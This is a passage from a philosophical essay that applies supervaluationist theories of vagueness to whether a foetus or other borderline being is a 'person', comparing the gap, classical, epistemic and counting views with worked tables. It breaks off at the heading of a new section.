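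McBrayer objects that this position, which philosophers call nihilism, makes us give up a great deal. If "person" is incoherent, then there are no persons, and by the same reasoning nothing is red, bald or tall. Kerckhove and Waller tried to keep tables, books and automobiles on the grounds that we can define these by stipulation without ethical worries. But they had themselves argued that stipulation doesn't help with "person", and McBrayer points out that a stipulated size for books would do just as little for our ordinary notion of a book.

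His reply that "abuse", "reckless driving" and "competency" are vague but still useful doesn't depend on which theory of vagueness is right. It refutes the claim that vagueness alone makes a word useless, but a word can be useful in clear cases and no help in disputed ones.

McBrayer uses the gap view to show that "person" remains useful on at least one solution to the sorites. If a newly fertilised egg is a person on no admissible sharpening and a foetus shortly before birth is one on all of them, we can use the word to settle something about both very early and very late abortions. But McBrayer concedes that the beings in between are "exactly the sorts of cases relevant in the abortion debate".

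Opponents of abortion often argue from the premise that the foetus is a person, and some defenders of abortion argue from the premise that it is not. On the gap view, neither premise is true when the foetus is a borderline person, so neither argument is sound. The view does not supply alternative arguments.

On the epistemic view, we would have a reason for caution. McBrayer imagines the owner of a derelict building that is empty all winter and full of people all summer. The people arrive one day in spring, but the owner doesn't know which day, so demolishing the building in spring would take an unnecessary risk of killing somebody. If "person" has a hidden boundary, ending a life in the borderline range carries the same kind of risk. On the gap view there is no hidden fact to be wrong about, so a defender must either find another reason for caution or accept that there may be none. McBrayer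 suggests looking at the proportion of sharpenings on which a being is a person, but this goes beyond the gap view.

Even the clear cases depend on which sharpenings are admissible. McBrayer notes that if every stage of foetal development counts as a person on at least one sharpening but not on another, a foetus is a borderline person throughout its development. This could easily happen, since Larmer thinks that a person exists from conception and Tooley thinks that even a newborn baby is not yet one. If either view is an admissible way to sharpen "person", the gap view would not settle whether a foetus is a person at any stage.

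### A true "or" with neither half true

On the gap view, "The being at 5 is a person or it is not" is true, but neither half is true. Many people find this unacceptable. Varzi quotes the philosopher Jamie Tappenden's caricature of the critic, who stamps his foot and insists that if "either p or q" is true, then EITHER p OR q must be true.

Fine sets out the reasoning behind the complaint and admits that it would be perverse to deny its force. If a sentence with "or" is true, one of its halves is true. So either "it is a person" is true, or "it is not a person" is true and "it is a person" is false. Either way, there is no truth-value gap. Fine replies that the argument uses "true" in two senses. On any single sharpening, a true "or" sentence has a true half and there are no gaps. Gaps arise only across all the sharpenings, and the true half can differ from one sharpening to the next.

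Fine compares vague sentences to ambiguous ones, such as "John went to the bank", said of a man who has gone fishing. The sentence is true if "bank" means the side of a river and false if it means a place that keeps money. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both readings, and Fine thinks that we can therefore call it true without choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the philosopher Michael Tye. Logicians usually ask for a sentence to be disambiguated before they apply logic to it. If a sentence would be true however we disambiguated it, that might show only that it would have had a truth value if we had done so.

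Ordinary speech gives the gap view better support. If a man is on the border between tall and average height, I can't sincerely say that he is tall or that he is of average height, but I can say that he is one or the other. This example is also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which points out that the epistemic view explains it equally well, because the combined statement is more likely to be true than either half alone.

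Fine can explain why people might still hesitate over "it is a person or it is not". They may hear it as "it is clearly a person or it is clearly not", which is false of a borderline person. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't remove the underlying oddity, which also arises in the claim that some score is the first.

Defenders of gaps hold that it can be true that some score is the first without there being a score of which this is true. Debts can work this way. If a will leaves a niece "one of my paintings", she is owed a painting, although there is no particular painting that she is owed. Critics think that if it is true that some score is the first, this must be true of a particular score, just as some particular painting must be hanging in the hall if one of the paintings is hanging there.

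### "True if and only if"

Most philosophers accept that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for other sentences. Williamson argued that this principle is incompatible with truth-value gaps. His argument, applied to the being at 5, is as follows.

1. "This being is a person" is true if and only if this being is a person.
2. "This being is not a person" is true if and only if this being is not a person.
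3. This being is a person or it is not a person.
4. If this being is a person, then "this being is a person" is true (from line 1).
5. If this being is not a person, then "this being is not a person" is true (from line 2).
6. So "this being is a person" is true or "this being is not a person" is true (from lines 3, 4 and 5).
7. If the second of these sentences is true, the first is false. So "this being is a person" is true or false.

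The last line contradicts the gap view. Its defenders accept line 3, a tautology, so they must give up line 1 or line 2. They can do this if truth is super-truth. In the model, the being at 5 is a person on only two of the three sharpenings, so "'this being is a person' is true" is false on all three. On thresholds 4 and 5 the being is a person, so the two sides of line 1 differ in truth value and the line is false. On threshold 6 it is not a person, and line 2 is false for the corresponding reason. Each line is therefore unsettled, and a defender of gaps doesn't have to assert either.

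The gap view keeps only a weaker link between a sentence and the claim that it is true. According to Varzi, the popular response is that each follows from the other. If "this being is a person" is super-true, so is "'this being is a person' is true", and vice versa. Williamson thinks this isn't enough, because he considers the stronger principle central to any respectable notion of truth. Suppose a doctor writes "this being is a person" on a form about a borderline case, and her colleague remarks that if the being is a person, then what she wrote is true. The gap view leaves this remark unsettled, even though it sounds trivial.

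Varzi points to a second notion of truth that makes the colleague's remark trivial. In this sense, a sentence is true on a sharpening just when it holds on that sharpening. Lines 1 and 2 are then super-true, but so is line 7. Nobody could therefore use this notion to express the idea that claims about borderline persons lack a truth value. A defender of truth-value gaps needs super-truth for that, and must accept that the familiar principle sometimes fails for super-truth.

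### The logic of "definitely"

To describe a language's borderline cases in that same language, we need a word like "definitely". Something is definitely a person only if it is a person on every admissible sharpening, so "the being at 5 is definitely a person" is false whichever threshold we consider.

| Sentence about the being at 5 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a person" | true | true | false |
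| "It is definitely a person" | false | false | false |
| "If it is a person, it is definitely a person" | false | false | true |
| "It is a person, but not definitely a person" | true | true | false |
| "It is definitely a person or definitely not a person" | false | false | false |

If validity means that true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and truth is super-truth, then "it is a person, so it is definitely a person" is a valid argument, because whenever the premise is true on every sharpening, the conclusion is true too. Varzi, following Williamson, lists four of the most familiar rules of classical logic that fail if this argument is valid.

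**Conditional proof** lets us turn a valid argument into a true conditional. From the argument above, we would get "if it is a person, it is definitely a person". For the being at 5, this conditional is false on thresholds 4 and 5, so the conditional is not super-true.

Contraposition is the rule that if an argument is valid, so is the argument from the denial of its conclusion to the denial of its premise. Applied to "it is a person, so it is definitely a person", the rule would give "it is not definitely a person, so it is not a person". For the being at 5, the premise of this second argument is true, but its conclusion is unsettled.

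Reductio allows us to deny whatever leads to a contradiction. Suppose it is true that the being is a person but not definitely a person. Then it is true that it is a person, and so true that it is definitely a person, which contradicts the second half of the supposition. Reductio would let us conclude that it is not the case that the being is a person but not definitely one. But the sentence we would be denying is true on two of the three thresholds.

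Argument by cases lets us draw a conclusion from "p or q" if it follows from p and also from q. If a being is a person, it is definitely a person, and therefore either definitely a person or definitely not one. If it is not a person, it is definitely not one, and the same conclusion follows. Since it either is a person or is not, argument by cases would let us conclude that it is definitely one or definitely the other, which is false of every borderline person.

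McBrayer lists these failures among the drawbacks of supervaluationism. They are less serious than they sound, because in each case the rule would have led us to a conclusion we shouldn't accept about a borderline person, so we would want to block the reasoning somewhere. Oddly, a defender of truth-value gaps accepts the step "it is a person, so it is definitely a person" and blocks the reasoning by rejecting the rules instead.

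Keefe replies that the rules fail only when the language contains "definitely" or a similar expression, and that small changes repair them. If q follows from p, her version of conditional proof lets us assert only "if definitely p, then q". Her version of argument by cases must start from "definitely p or definitely q". Neither leads from truths to untruths about the being at 5. But Varzi reports Brian Weatherson's objection that the new rules are too weak to replace the old ones. We can't use them to prove even "if it is a person, it is a person", since the new conditional proof gives only "if it is definitely a person, it is a person". We could keep the old rules for arguments without "definitely" and use the new ones elsewhere, though Varzi finds this ugly. He adds that the new rules are also too strong, because they imply that whatever is definitely a person is definitely definitely a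 person, which rules out vagueness about who is definitely a person.

### Two kinds of validity

The failures depend on how we define validity. An argument is globally valid if its conclusion is true on every sharpening whenever its premises are true on every sharpening. It is locally valid if, on each sharpening, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. "It is a person, so it is definitely a person" is globally valid but not locally valid, because on the sharpening that sets the threshold at 4, the being at 5 is a person but not definitely one.

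All four rules hold for local validity, because each sharpening is classical. The two kinds of validity agree for arguments that have a single conclusion and don't contain "definitely" or anything like it. Most reasoning about persons is of this sort, so the earlier claims about what follows from being a person don't depend on which kind of validity we choose.

Varzi prefers local validity. Williamson objects that local validity doesn't fit supervaluationism, since its definition doesn't mention super-truth, and Keefe agrees. If truth is super-truth and a good argument preserves truth, then a supervaluationist ought to want global validity. Varzi answers that we often reason from premises that aren't super-true. Somebody might say, "I'm not sure whether this twin is a person, but supposing that she is, her sister, who has the same capacities, must be one too." The speaker is supposing only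 that the line falls somewhere that includes the first twin, not that the twin is a person on every sharpening, and is asking what else the line would then include.

Local validity has its own problems. One is that the popular response to Williamson's truth argument no longer works. When truth is super-truth, the inference from "this being is a person" to "'this being is a person' is true" isn't locally valid, so a sentence and the claim that it is true no longer follow from each other. Varzi resorts to his second notion of truth, which can't express truth-value gaps.

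Another problem, which he mentions in a footnote, concerns arguments with several conclusions, which are valid if the premises guarantee at least one of them. For example, it is true that the being at 6 is a person. Given that premise, at least one of four conclusions holds on each sharpening: the step from 6 to 5 fails, the step from 5 to 4 fails, the step from 4 to 3 fails, or the being at 3 is a person. The argument is therefore locally valid, yet none of its four conclusions is true. The critic who objected to the treatment of "or" could make the same objection here.

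Keefe thinks we don't have to choose once and for all, because which arguments we should endorse can depend on our purposes. Usually we want to get from truths to truths. She suggests that in a court it may matter more to avoid inferring a falsehood, so we might accept an argument whose conclusion is only guaranteed not to be false. She thinks local validity is a poor fit for arguments with "definitely", because if speakers decided that the being at 5 was a person, "it is definitely a person" could not remain false.

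Varzi counts seven notions of validity available to a supervaluationist, but prefers to use the local one and express the others in terms of it. An argument is globally valid exactly when the argument we get by writing "it is super-true that" before each premise and each conclusion is locally valid. So "it is a person, so it is definitely a person" becomes "it is super-true that it is a person, so it is super-true that it is definitely a person". This seems the better policy for moral argument in particular. If somebody reasons from the claim that an embryo is a person, we need to know whether she is asserting it as a settled truth or supposing it to see what follows, and the difference is easy to miss when she would use the same words for both.

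### Fine's change of mind

In *The possibility of vagueness*, Fine (2015) proposed a theory that differs from the supervaluational approach he had advocated in 1975. He developed it in a short book, *Vagueness: A Global Approach* (2020). His main complaint is about borderline cases. Supervaluationists, like most other philosophers, explain a word's vagueness by saying that something about particular cases is indeterminate. Fine now thinks that vagueness concerns a whole range of cases and not any single one, and that we can express it by logical means alone, without "definitely".

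The model shows a possible problem with the older picture. If we go down the scale and label each being "definitely a person", "borderline" or "definitely not a person", the label changes between 6 and 5 and again between 4 and 3, so a series that was meant to have no sharp boundary has two. Ditter (2020), in *Fine on the Possibility of Vagueness*, explains that the new theory is meant to avoid an impossibility result that Fine published in 2008. Roughly, Fine showed that in a language with "definitely", no description of such a series can allow for clear cases at both ends and also rule out every sharp way of classifying its members.

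On the new theory, someone who has to judge each being in the series must suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no particular being about which she must do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares borderline status to the bubble in a spirit level, which moves, and to heaviness, which depends on a gravitational field. A being is borderline only relative to a range of cases. So nobody could say of an embryo considered by itself that there is no fact about whether it is a person, and the gap view would lose its starting point.

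Fine also gave up part of the classical logic he had once defended. He still holds that we can never deny "this being is a person or it is not", though we need not affirm it. He does deny the long statement that joins such claims down the scale: "the being at 7 is a person or it is not, and the being at 6 is a person or it is not, and so on". If we accepted this statement, we would have to accept a cutoff.

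The new logic is much weaker than the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson complains that it invalidates even more innocent inferences than intuitionistic logic does. When "baby" and "child" are contrasting words, as before, nobody is both a baby and a child. If Martin is a baby, we still can't always conclude in Fine's logic that he is not a child, because that conclusion requires "Martin is a child" to fail both on the present way of using the words and on every other way compatible with it.

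Ditter makes a related point about negation. The inference about Martin would be valid if "not" obeyed reductio, since "Martin is a child" contradicts the two premises. Ditter proves that if we add any negation that obeys reductio to the language, the impossibility returns and Fine's solution to the sorites also fails. Fine answers this sort of challenge by denying that there is such a negation and saying that we only seem to understand one. This is a strong claim about an ordinary word like "not", especially since Fine once thought it an advantage of supervaluationism that it left classical logic unchanged.

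Other philosophers defend the idea that a single case can be borderline on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the riddle of whether you have decapitated a two-headed man if you cut off one of his heads. There seems to be no answer, and we can see that without comparing him to a series of slightly different men. Some borderline persons are similar. A being that reasons and communicates but has no conception of itself is puzzling because of its mixture of traits, whether or not it is part of such a series.

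## The view that such claims are true or false with no fact as to which

One can accept everything supervaluationists hold about sharpenings and still reject truth-value gaps. That there are many admissible sharpenings doesn't determine what makes "this being is a person" true. As Williams explains, gaps appear if we define truth as truth on every sharpening. If we defined it as truth on at least one, claims about borderline persons would be both true and false. If we defined it by the percentage of sharpenings on which a claim is true, they would be true to some degree.

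Williams calls his view classical supervaluationism, and it uses none of these definitions. On this view, a claim is true if it is true on the one correct sharpening, but it is indeterminate which sharpening is correct. So "the being at 5 is a person" is either true or false, but it is indeterminate which. Traditional supervaluationists deny that any sharpening is correct. According to *Supervaluationism and good reasoning* (2018), they hold that the use of a language determines only which sentences are super-true and which are super-false.

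### Applying the method to "true"

Roberts, in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, reaches much the same position by treating "true" as another word whose interpretation depends on the sharpening. This is Varzi's second notion of truth, on which "it is true that this being is a person" holds on a sharpening exactly when the being is a person on that sharpening. We can add a correct sharpening to the model by stipulating that, on each sharpening, that sharpening is the correct one.

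| Sentence about the being at 5 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 6 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is a person" | true | true | false | unsettled |
| "It is true that it is a person" | true | true | false | unsettled |
| "It is true that it is a person if and only if it is a person" | true | true | true | super-true |
| "It is true or false that it is a person" | true | true | true | super-true |
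| "The correct threshold is 5" | false | true | false | unsettled |
| "Exactly one threshold is correct" | true | true | true | super-true |
| "It is definitely a person" | false | false | false | super-false |

On this view, the doctor's colleague is right that if the being is a person, then what the doctor wrote is true. Williamson argues from such remarks that every claim is true or false. His argument is sound, and a classical supervaluationist welcomes its conclusion. Roberts can also define validity locally and keep all the classical rules of inference. Roberts doesn't equate truth with super-truth, so Williamson's objection to local validity doesn't affect him.

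The penumbral connections still hold on this view, because they depend only on what is true on every sharpening. The answer to the sorites also still works. As Roberts points out, it never required truth-value gaps. It requires only the assumption that whatever is super-false is false.

He accuses defenders of gaps of a "failure of nerve" because they apply the method to "bald" but not to "true". If each sharpening also fixes the meaning of "true", then "'Mark is bald' has a truth value" holds on all of them, so a supervaluationist ought to accept it. A defender of gaps can answer that "true" doesn't vary between sharpenings, because it already takes all of them into account. That answer is consistent, but it assumes that truth is super-truth, which is the point in dispute.

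The choice affects what we should think about a borderline foetus. On the gap view, "it is a person" and "it is not a person" are both untrue, and Williams argues that somebody who knows this should have no confidence in either. On the classical view, one of the two claims is true, but it is indeterminate which, so it is also indeterminate what an omniscient being would believe. The classical view fits abortion debates, where each side usually thinks that one of them must be right, but it gives neither side any hope of showing which one is.

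### Precise languages and precise interpretations

What would make a sharpening the correct one depends partly on what a sharpening is. Varzi distinguishes two main answers. The first is that a sharpening is a precise language. On this view, English is a cluster of languages that share their words but differ slightly over where "person" applies, and our practices have failed to settle which of them we speak. The second, more popular answer is that there is only one language, and a sharpening is a precise interpretation of it. On this view, our practices were meant to select one interpretation but did not.

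This choice doesn't affect the status of ordinary sentences. If two precise languages differ only over "person", we can treat them as two interpretations of that word, and we can also treat two interpretations as two languages.

Fodor and Lepore object that sharpenings violate the meaning of a vague word. How we understand sharpenings matters for this objection. If we replace "person" with a precise word, the replacement has no borderline cases and part of the meaning is lost. If we keep the word and consider how its interpretation could become more precise, we can say with Fine that the ways of making it precise already belong to its meaning. Varzi mentions another reply, that if English is just a cluster of precise languages, then examining those languages is examining English.

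Varzi suggests that a precise word can replace a vague one only if speakers could decide to use it and all know that they had done so. People could easily agree that childhood ends on the eighteenth birthday, but it is much harder to imagine them following a rule that a person begins to exist at a particular binding of protein strands.

A classical supervaluationist has reason to treat English as one language with many possible interpretations rather than as a cluster of languages. No language in such a cluster has a better claim than the others to be the correct one. If English is a single language whose words each have an extension (the set of things the word applies to), it makes more sense to hold that one interpretation is correct and to ask whether anything settles which one it is.

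### Two notions of truth

Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin also treat sharpenings as interpretations of one language, and they distinguish truth from definite truth. In *Two Conceptions of Truth?*, McGee (2005) develops this distinction from the work of Hartry Field. McGee compares "true" to "mass" before the theory of relativity. Physicists used one word for what turned out to be two quantities, rest mass and inertial mass, and nobody noticed because the two almost always agreed.

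In the thinner sense of "true", "Clare is poor" is true if and only if Clare is poor, because of what "true" means. By classical logic, either "Clare is poor" or "Clare is not poor" is then true, whatever her finances. In the weightier sense, which McGee calls determinate truth, either sentence is true only if speakers' use of its words, the context and Clare's finances together make it true. If she is a borderline case, neither sentence is determinately true.

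The distinction between truth and determinate truth rarely affects what speakers say. Nobody can identify a sentence that is true but not determinately true, because any sentence we can recognise as true is determinately true. At most, we can say that one of a pair, such as "it is a person" and "it is not a person", is true although neither is determinately true.

McGee also has a good reason for keeping classical logic. The population of Canada isn't a sharply defined number, because immigration status is sometimes unclear. If a "there is" statement could be true only if it had a determinately true example, it would be untrue that the population is less than fifty million, and demographers would have to stop using ordinary statistics. A count of the persons in a hospital would have the same problem if one of the patients was a borderline person. We should still be able to say that there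 are fewer than a thousand, even though no exact figure is determinately right.

If McGee is right, part of the dispute between the gap view and the classical view is about which notion to call "truth", and he says that choice doesn't much matter. A defender of gaps who accepts the thinner notion and a classical supervaluationist who accepts the weightier one could agree about every sentence in the table above. They would still disagree about which notion should guide belief, and Williams's argument about confidence shows that this is a real disagreement.

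### A hidden line or an empty claim

Williamson anticipated a version of supervaluationism without truth-value gaps and thought it collapsed into his own epistemic view. If truth isn't super-truth, "definitely" is no longer connected with truth and has to be explained some other way. He suggested that the only explanation left is that competent speakers can't know whether a borderline person is a person. The objection is sharper against Roberts, because his view implies that there is a precise boundary between persons and other beings, yet he refuses to say where it lies. He has to explain how "it is indeterminate which sharpening is correct" differs from "nobody can find out which sharpening is correct", since the second would make the boundary a hidden cutoff.

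Roberts answers that "there is a fact of the matter" has two meanings. It can mean only that a sentence is true or false, and in this sense there is a fact about whether the being at 5 is a person. It can also mean that the world, together with everything that gives our words their meanings, determines whether the sentence is true or false, and in this sense there is no fact. Williamson holds that facts such as how we use "person" fix its extension in a way we can't trace, whereas Roberts holds that they fix only a range of sharpenings, so not even God could know where the boundary lies.

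He illustrates this with a game in which players talk about their favourite US president, and whatever a player declares about his favourite counts as true. Suppose a player declares only that his favourite is a twentieth-century president. The others must accept that this president was a Democrat or a Republican, since every president of that century was one or the other, but nothing in the rules makes it correct to say which.

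One might insist that God must know whether Clare is poor, because if she is, God knows that she is, and if she isn't, God knows that too. McGee replies that we are describing God's knowledge in human words. God knows Clare's income and how every speaker uses "poor", but these facts may not settle whether she is poor.

Like Fine with "nice", McGee and McLaughlin invent a word to give a clear case where there is no fact as to whether a word applies. In their example, described in the reading notes *McG/McL, Ch 5* (2010), all dogs are "dommals", only mammals are dommals, and there is no further rule. Williamson could say that a cat isn't a dommal, on the grounds that the rules don't do enough to make "dommal" true of cats. But then "dommal" would apply to exactly the same animals as "dog", although speakers wouldn't use the two words alike. The example makes it plausible that a word can lack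 a complete extension. It is weaker evidence about "person", which nobody introduced by a rule, and McGee admits that he can't refute Williamson with a well-confirmed theory of how meanings arise, because he doesn't have one.

Moral words pose a special problem for the epistemic view, because Williamson's explanation of why we can't know where a word's boundary lies relies on the boundary shifting with usage. Williams recalls a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons in which two societies use "permissible" in the same practical role, but one applies it by a consequentialist standard and the other by Kant's categorical imperative. A visitor would conclude that the societies disagree about what is permissible, not that they are talking about different things. So even a large change in usage seems not to move the boundary of "permissible", and if "person" is a moral word, the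 same may be true of it. Defenders of the epistemic view would then need another explanation of why nobody can find the boundary.

This is also awkward for Roberts, who traces indeterminacy to the facts that give words their meanings. A classical supervaluationist about the moral use of "person" may do better to say that the moral facts themselves are unsettled. Elizabeth Barnes and Williams treat indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world. Critics will ask whether anyone can understand "indeterminate" if nobody can define it in other terms. Barnes and Williams defend the notion as intelligible in *Response to Eklund*, but Matti Eklund finds their defence unpersuasive.

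Roberts's distinction answers the charge that his view is really the epistemic one, but it is still odd for a sentence to be true when nothing makes it true. He concedes that this is puzzling, and replies that every supervaluationist must already accept "it is a person or it is not" without any fact as to which. This is a fair reply to defenders of truth-value gaps, but it won't persuade anyone who already found that claim unacceptable.

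### Braun and Sider on strict untruth

Iacona, in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing*, proposes a different way to keep classical logic without hidden boundaries. He imagines a cat lying half on a mat and half on the floor, and a grandmother in the next room who guesses that it is on the mat. The cat would count as on the mat if she were worried about muddy paws, but not if she were worried about the cat getting cold. As things are, what she has in mind isn't specific enough to be true or false. Every way of making it specific would make her sentence true or false, but she hasn't said any of those more specific things. Similarly, somebody who calls the being at 5 a person may have said nothing that could be true or false.

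Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, extend this kind of verdict to every vague sentence. They compare vagueness to ambiguity. On their view, a sentence needs a unique meaning to be true or false, and a vague word has many equally good candidate meanings. So "a man with no hairs on his head is bald" and "a healthy adult is a person" are both strictly untrue.

On this view, people can go on making such claims. A sentence counts as approximately true if it is true on every legitimate way of making its words precise. Speakers usually ignore vagueness, often without realising it, and treat approximately true sentences as true. This does no harm, because the differences between the candidate meanings don't matter in those cases. In a borderline case, the vagueness is too obvious to ignore and the sentence is true on some candidate meanings and false on others, so speakers avoid both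 the sentence and its negation.

Approximate truth has the same structure as super-truth, but Braun and Sider think calling it truth is a mistake, partly because an "or" sentence can be super-true when neither half is. They also deny that "the patch is pink or the patch is red" even seems true of a borderline patch, because it prompts the question "Which is it?", which draws attention to the vagueness. People often respond to the sorites by saying that it depends on what you mean by "heap", and Braun and Sider think this is exactly right.

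An obvious objection is that the theory is itself vague and therefore untrue. Its defenders agree, but say that it is approximately true, which is all anyone achieves. If a critic points out that "approximately true" is also vague, they give the same answer. Their position is consistent, but it means they can never state the theory in a strictly true sentence.

The view is harder to accept when applied to borderline persons. "If it is a person, it can be wronged" is at best approximately true. When the being is a borderline case of both words, the sentence may draw attention to its vagueness, as the one about the patch does, and speakers would then have no good reason to assert it. The penumbral connection mattered only in these cases. "It depends on what you mean" is also a less satisfying reply about a patient than about a heap, because people who ask whether a patient is a person usually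 want to know how to treat her.

### Three questions about the being at 5

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". We are reluctant to say "yes" or "no", and the reason doesn't seem to be ignorance, as it is when we are asked whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. Any supervaluationist would expect the same reluctance about the being at 5. The views differ over what happens when we add "true" or "definitely" to the question.

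| View | "Is it a person?" | "Is it true that it is a person?" | "Is it definitely a person?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap view | neither "yes" nor "no" is true | no | no |
| Classical supervaluationism | "yes" or "no" is true, with no fact as to which | the same answer as to "Is it a person?" | no |
| McGee's two notions | as on the classical view, in the thinner sense of "true" | thinner sense: as for "Is it a person?"; weightier sense: no | no |
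| Braun and Sider | it depends on what you mean by "person" | no | no, if we ignore the vagueness of "definitely" |

For Braun and Sider, the strict answer to whether it is true that someone is a person would be "no" even for a healthy adult. On the gap view, it is "no" only for borderline cases and for beings that are clearly not persons. Suppose a family asks a nurse whether a patient in the borderline range is a person, and she declines to answer. If they then ask whether it is true that the patient is a person, a nurse who accepts the gap view has to say "no", and most families would take this as a "no" to their first question too. On the classical view, she can decline both questions. If the family wants to know whether the matter is settled, she can tell them that the patient is neither definitely a person nor definitely not one.

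## The view that the share of sharpenings matters

The gap view and classical supervaluationism both put every borderline person in the same class, whether it is a person on nearly all admissible sharpenings or on hardly any. McBrayer suggests that we could sort these beings further, an idea he credits to Matt McGrath. On this counting view, a being that is a person on only 1 of 1,000 admissible sharpenings would have less moral standing than one that is a person on 500 of them.

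The counting view would help most in comparing borderline cases, where the gap view is weakest. If a foetus is a borderline person from conception to birth, the gap view gives no basis for judging whether an abortion in the eighth month is worse than one in the first week. But the share of sharpenings on which the foetus is a person may rise as it develops, so the later abortion can count as more serious on the counting view.

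Kerckhove and Waller complained that degree views make us take the moral decision again, because we have to ask whether a being with half a degree of personhood has rights, or one with a hundredth. McBrayer thinks this is unfair, since rights needn't be all or nothing. He quotes the philosopher Norman Gillespie, who argued in 1977 that a foetus's right to live gets stronger as it develops, though even near birth it is weaker than its mother's. A defender of counting sharpenings can likewise say that a being's rights get stronger as the share of sharpenings that count it as a person grows.

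Unlike the degrees of an ordinary degree view, shares obey the laws of probability, as Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) show in *Quantitative supervaluationism*. A conjunction can therefore have a lower share than either of its halves. In the model, for example, "the being at 5 is a person and it is not" has a share of 0, and "if it is a person, it can be wronged" has a share of 1, so the counting view keeps the penumbral connections.

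Williamson objected to supervaluationist degrees of truth on the grounds that David can be braver than Saul even though both are clearly brave. Iacona and Iaquinto reply that the share for "David is brave" doesn't have to be higher just because he is braver. In the model, the beings at 6 and 10 both have a share of 1 and so have equal standing, which is what most people believe about adults of different abilities. But the being at 3 has a share of 0, the same as a pebble, even though it has interests on most sharpenings. The counting view is therefore plausible only as an account of the standing that comes with being a person, not of moral standing in general.

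### Different ways of counting

The being at 4 is a person on one of the three thresholds for "person", so its share is 1/3. But we could instead count the ordered combinations of thresholds for "has interests", "can be wronged" and "person". The being at 4 is a person on 5 of these 21 combinations, so its share is 5/21.

| What we count | Number of sharpenings | Share for the being at 4 | Share for the being at 5 |
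|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for "person" | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Thresholds for "person", with half points allowed | 5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Ordered pairs for "can be wronged" and "person" | 8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| Ordered triples that add "has interests" | 21 | 5/21 | 13/21 |

The share falls in the last row because a low threshold for "person" leaves fewer positions below it for the other two thresholds. Of the combinations, 5 put the threshold for "person" at 4, 8 put it at 5, and 8 put it at 6. The being at 4 hasn't changed, and it would be strange if taking more words into account lowered its moral standing.

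Finer scales make the problem worse, because as we allow ever smaller fractions of a point, the share for the being at 4 shrinks towards 0, although it remains a borderline person. On a continuous scale with all thresholds from 4 to 6 weighted equally, the share for the being at 5 is 1/2. If we had measured the same capacities by the square of the score, the thresholds would run from 16 to 36, the same being would be at 25, and equal weighting would give it a share of 9/20.

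The view needs a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of sharpenings, and a reason for using it. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, uses simple proportions when there are finitely many sharpenings, but is agnostic about whether any single measure captures their "relative number" when there are infinitely many. Iacona and Iaquinto let some sharpenings be more admissible than others. For example, if the thresholds 4, 5 and 6 have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the share for the being at 5 is 3/4. This fits the feeling that a middling threshold is a more natural reading of "person" than an extreme one. They admit that weighting the sharpenings doesn't solve the problem of higher-order vagueness, because the weights are themselves precise.

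If sharpenings are weighted, the weights need a source. Williams mentions that we might weight sharpenings by how well they fit the facts that give words their meanings. Decock and Douven (2017) derive degrees of closeness to clear truth from the way our concepts relate to each other, and argue that these degrees plausibly behave like probabilities. Either proposal might explain why people are readier to call one man bald than another. It is harder to see why a foetus's claim to life should be stronger because a certain reading of "person" fits our usage or our other concepts better. Weighting each sharpening by how plausible it is as a moral view about who has a right to life would measure our uncertainty between moral views, and the vagueness of "person" would play no part.

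McBrayer's example requires only a ranking, and some rankings don't depend on how the sharpenings are weighted. The being at 5 clears every threshold that the being at 4 clears, so no choice of weights can give it a lower share. But the weights can affect the ranking when beings have different mixtures of traits. If one being feels but doesn't speak and another speaks but doesn't feel, each may be a person on sharpenings that exclude the other. We could then put either being ahead by dividing the requirement it meets, feeling or speech, into several slightly different sharpenings.

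### Sharpenings as voters

If the measure problem were solved, a defender of counting might hope to say which borderline beings are persons, for instance those with a share above one half. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, examine rules of this kind. They use the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a court or a committee can combine its members' opinions on connected questions. They treat each sharpening as a voter that accepts some sentences and rejects the others, and a rule combines these votes to determine which sentences are true. They start with five conditions on the rule.

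1. It gives a verdict for every possible combination of votes, provided that each voter is consistent and has no truth-value gaps.
2. If some sentences count as true, so does whatever follows from them.
3. If all the voters agree about every sentence, their shared verdict is the overall one.
4. Whether a sentence counts as true depends only on how the voters vote on that sentence.
5. Every voter can make a difference to the overall verdict in at least one possible case.

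Their first theorem is that the only rule that meets all five conditions equates truth with super-truth, so that a sentence is true exactly when every sharpening makes it true. They assume at least two sharpenings and a set of sentences that we can negate and join with "and".

In the proof, a set of sharpenings is winning for a sentence if the sentence counts as true whenever it is true on exactly those sharpenings. The fourth condition lets us describe any rule by listing the winning sets for each sentence. The second condition and the logical links between sentences then imply that the same sets win for every sentence, and that a winning set still wins if we add sharpenings to it. The third condition implies that the set of all sharpenings wins and the empty set doesn't.

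The overlap of any two winning sets is also a winning set. Suppose p is true on exactly the sharpenings in one winning set, and q on exactly those in another. Then p and q both count as true, so by the second condition "p and q" must also count as true. But "p and q" is true only on the sharpenings that the two sets share, so their overlap wins too. If we keep taking overlaps, we reach a smallest winning set, which can't be empty. A sentence counts as true exactly when it is true on every sharpening in that set. Any sharpening outside it would never make a difference, which the fifth condition forbids, so the smallest winning set contains all the sharpenings.

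With infinitely many sharpenings, as on a continuous scale, there may be no smallest winning set. Suppose a sentence counts as true when it is true on all but finitely many sharpenings. This rule meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because changing the sentence's truth value on one sharpening never makes a finite number of exceptions infinite. List and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds in the infinite case.

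### Truth on one sharpening

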